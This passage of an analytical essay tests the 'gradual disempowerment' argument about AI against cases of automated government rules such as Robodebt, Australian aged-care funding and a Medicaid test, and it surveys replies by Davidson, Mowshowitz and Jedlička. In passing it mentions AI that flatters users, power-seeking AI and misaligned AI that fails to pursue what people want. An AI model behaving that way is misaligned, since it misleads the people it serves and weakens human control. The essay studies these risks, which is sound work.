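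There is good evidence for the argument's first premise, that institutions tend to favor rules machines can enforce easily. Denmark made this preference official policy, the British government defended Universal Credit's calculation by citing the needs of automation, and law students narrowed "undue hardship" because they thought software required it.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect such changes. Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI developers wrongly treat the world as fixed, when people and organisations adapt to a system once it is in use. For example, after an employer starts screening applicants with software, its staff may revise their procedures "to accommodate or counteract the tool". The paper supports this with examples and theory, but doesn't measure how often people accommodate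 a system or how often they counteract it.

The US government's Medicaid impairment test is a counterexample to the drift toward rules that machines can enforce easily, since it was harder to automate. Language models also remove part of the reason to replace standards with thresholds.

The cases can't show how common drift is, because they aren't a random sample. Inquiries and lawsuits draw attention to institutions that harmed people, so the cases probably make drift look more harmful than it usually is. They may also make drift look rarer than it is, since a change that nobody contested would leave little record.

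### What did human judgement protect?

Robodebt is the case that best fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that states need people's cooperation. Checking 400,000 people by hand, at two hours each, would have taken about 470 years of full-time work at 1,700 hours a year. Hundreds of officials would have seen debts that made no sense, and the scheme would have stalled if enough of them had refused to continue. With automation, the government needed far fewer people to cooperate.

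People designed Robodebt, and officials ignored advice that it might be unlawful. Human participation gives people a chance to object, but it doesn't ensure that they will or that anyone will listen.

People have also used their judgement to protect interests that few would now defend. Some credit managers used it to refuse loans to married women, and most of the American judges who overrode a bail algorithm made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. Automating such decisions may leave the people affected better off. Germany's upload thresholds also protected users from cruder automated filtering.

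A narrower version of the second premise has better support. Automation tends to remove judgement that relied on facts nobody recorded in a usable form. The people who lose most are therefore those whose cases depended on such facts, including the woman whose neighbour is moving away and the small firm whose supplier knows it well. The evidence does not suggest that these people are always poor or powerless, though in welfare they often are.

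### Can anyone still correct the rule?

The evidence supports the third premise fairly well inside institutions. An agency that bans overrides, or a lender that never hears from the people it refused, has fewer ways to learn that its rule is wrong. Outside bodies did better in the cases, though some were slow.

| Change | Who corrected it | Time taken | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | The government, facing a court case | Over four years | No new debts based only on averaging |
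| Australia's ban on aged-care overrides | Parliament | Under a year, plus about three months to take effect | An exception for complex conditions |
| The Medicaid impairment test | A federal judge | Five months | The test struck down |

These three cases are too few and too different to show a trend. But they show that courts and parliaments could still change what the software did, and that a great many people can suffer before that happens.

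Parliaments sometimes changed the law to fit a practice they could have corrected, as with Australia's income apportionment and Denmark's faulty debt records. But both parliaments acted publicly and had practical reasons, so these cases look more like democracies making questionable compromises than losing control.

The premise would be much stronger if courts, ombudsmen and journalists came to rely on the same AI as the agencies they check. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, all of whom appeal. Its internal review misses 20% of the mistakes, so 200 people go to a tribunal. If the tribunal also misses 20%, independently of the agency, 40 people remain wrongly refused. If the tribunal uses the agency's model and misses the same mistakes, all 200 do. Meta's plan to use AI to estimate how many violations its systems have missed carries a similar risk, but the courts that dealt with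 Robodebt and Medicaid were independent of the software.

### What prevents a return?

Budgets help keep altered rules in place, as the arguments over software costs in Britain and the United States show. Cost gives politicians a reason to leave a bad rule alone, but a legislature can still decide to pay to change it.

Kulveit and colleagues rely more on competition, in which those who keep people involved lose out to those who don't. A welfare agency has no rival for its claimants, so this pressure reaches it only indirectly, through a government that wants to spend less. Lenders have rivals, but competition can favour judgement when judgement makes money. The suppliers in the slider experiment, for example, had a financial reason to keep their discretion.

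Competition offers much less protection to people whose losses don't hurt the institution, such as rejected applicants or users of a dominant platform. Meta's replacement of reviewers is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe if the main purpose was to save money, which Meta denies.

Nothing in the cases resembles the irreversible stage that Christiano described on the AXRP podcast. Australia's government was able to stop raising debts from averaged income alone once it decided to. The obstacles had been a lack of political will and the slow pace of the law, rather than the software.

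### Bureaucracy before AI

Institutions used crude measurements to govern long before computers. France taxed doors and windows, and clerks added up credit scores by hand. This history supports the first premise but makes the conclusion less likely, because many states that gave people surnames and standard measures later gave them the vote.

Kulveit and colleagues' answer is that those states still needed people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone had to know what to calculate, whereas AI could eventually do both. This is reasonable, but it makes the drift toward machine-enforceable rules less important to their argument. If the danger comes from institutions no longer needing people, measurable rules matter mainly because they make people easier to replace. Tracking how many people's cooperation a government needs would then be a better way to monitor the danger than counting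 the thresholds in its rules.

Fixed rules also protect people from biased or corrupt officials, as in the street-stall example. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could reduce petty corruption, but they also point out that AI systems controlled by governments wouldn't challenge authority out of personal conviction, as officials sometimes do. Removing discretion therefore also makes it harder for good officials to resist a bad government. Which effect matters more depends on who writes the rules and whether citizens can remove those who write them.

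A rigid rule may also be easier to contest than a language model's unwritten judgement. German rights holders could argue about a specific number of seconds, but a Facebook user may never learn what led to the model's decision. Such unexplained decisions are closer than a speed limit to the opaque government that Kulveit and colleagues fear. One of their proposals would require AI systems, or their outputs, to be understandable enough for people to navigate the law unaided.

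Some machine-enforceable rules might help prevent disempowerment, as long as people can appeal when the rules produce wrong results. But a rule can be measurable without being easy to understand. Australia's aged-care algorithm uses fixed answers, but the Ombudsman wasn't sure that even experts could reproduce its results.

### Would everyone lose power, or only some people?

People wrote the rules in all of these cases, and some of them benefited. Robodebt's designers expected it to save the government money at the expense of welfare recipients. Such a scheme transfers power from some people to others, whereas the full thesis is that humanity as a whole would lose control.

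Kulveit complained in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that thoughtful people who engage with other arguments about existential risk tend to avoid this one. Tom Davidson engaged with it at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepted that most people could lose influence once governments and employers no longer needed their work. But he doubted that everyone would lose it unless AI was *misaligned*, meaning it failed to pursue what people wanted from it.

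Davidson's reasons cover all three areas of the original argument:

- In the economy, people would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned.
- In culture, people with money would still decide what to buy, and others would copy those who were visibly doing well.
- In politics, the leaders of the main states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement.

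He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though people have solved alignment, were about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also questioned whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since well-aligned AI might govern better than people.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so relying on capital means relying more on the state. He also doubted that the people formally in charge of an institution really control it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say over the taxes or the spending. AI that served a government as an institution could similarly leave the government's leaders approving decisions they hadn't shaped.

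Another participant in the discussion thought the King was a poor example because English monarchs didn't lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, used the English aristocracy instead. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. This is a better analogy for a gradual loss, but the people who gained the wealth were also human, so it supports Davidson's point about power passing between groups as much as it supports Duvenaud's.

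The officials who approve aged-care funding in Australia sign every decision but can't change the funding class, rather like the King, who signs laws he can't change. But the minister and parliament could change the rule, and parliament partly did. It would support Kulveit's view if a minister wanted to restore the override and found that the department could no longer make decisions without the algorithm.

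Davidson also expected people to deal with gradual problems as they emerged, with AI's help. Carl Shulman made a related objection to Christiano in 2019. He thought a world of partly aligned AI would not last, because people would use such AI to build better AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate people for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

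Rule drift gives some reason to doubt that better tools are enough. Tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's method while the scheme was running, so the government didn't need better tools to learn of the problem. Australia's aged-care department could have used its existing software to record what assessors would have decided. In both cases, more capable AI would have helped only if someone in charge had wanted to know the answer and act on it.

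Davidson tested his own view by making the best case he could for the other side. He imagined that people came to prefer AI that flattered them, and that companies stopped offering AI that told them unwelcome truths. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but it still worried him less than AI that seeks power or people who use AI to stage a coup.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the threat a major one even if people solve alignment, and he knows of no good solution. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, calls the problem potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but is very unsure how likely it is. It also allows that a society run by benevolent AI might be good.

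### Resistance

Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to conflict and collective action. In their account, each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička expects people's reactions to redirect or even reverse such trends, and these reactions could begin well before AI becomes as capable as people fear. He calls an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of such AI a *social singularity*.

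The cases support Jedlička's point about opposition. Robodebt's victims brought a class action, 25 states sued over the Medicaid rule, and an Australian senator introduced a bill to let assessors change the algorithm's results. But he doesn't assume that opponents always win, and he lists lock-in among the processes that could shape the future. He uses historical comparisons to suggest what might happen and doesn't try to estimate how often resistance succeeds.

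Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise. Trivedi and colleagues add that people who have no real say in a decision may stop accepting it as legitimate, and may then resist it, evade it or withdraw cooperation.

That withdrawal matters more when the institution still needs the people who withdraw, as it did in all of these cases. Claimants and their supporters had votes, and governments still relied on human workers, judges and taxpayers. The success of resistance so far is therefore good evidence about today's institutions, but much weaker evidence about the ones Kulveit and colleagues are worried about.

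### How far the cases reach

The evidence is strongest for harm to particular groups. Hundreds of thousands of Australians received unlawful debts, and British workers lost benefits because a payday moved. Automation was not the only cause, but it affected how many people were harmed or how hard it was to make an exception.

There is good evidence that some officials have lost discretion. Australia took discretion away from aged-care assessors by law, and its Robodebt scheme removed the official who would have checked each debt. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Denmark kept discretion for some family decisions, and many lenders could still depart from an algorithm's recommendation.

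A loss of collective control would mean that voters, lawmakers and courts tried to change a rule and failed because they depended on the software. No case shows this. The nearest may be that of the British worker paid every four weeks, who lost in the Court of Appeal. But the court was ruling on what the government was allowed to do, and Parliament could still have required the government to act differently.

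### Measuring lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues proposed ways to detect disempowerment but didn't apply them. For the economy, they suggested tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. For politics, their suggestions included tracking AI's role in legal processes, how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, and how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can understand it.

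Complexity would be a misleading measure of rule drift. A law that switched from "the majority of the year" to "more than 250 days" would be simpler and so seem to have improved, even though fewer people would qualify. Denmark's early pension would seem worse because parliament added special calculations to cover unusual working lives.

Researchers would learn more by taking a random sample of an agency's decisions and asking whether any official could have changed each result. They could also record how long the agency took to correct a rule after the first credible warning, and how many people the rule harmed in that time. They would need to look for warnings that had no effect as well as those that ended in a famous court case.

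Agencies automate at different times, so researchers could compare these figures before and after each agency automated, using agencies that hadn't yet automated as a control. If corrections took longer as agencies relied on fewer people, the third premise would gain its first systematic support. If corrections took the same time or less, Davidson's expectation that people can respond to problems as they arise would look more plausible.
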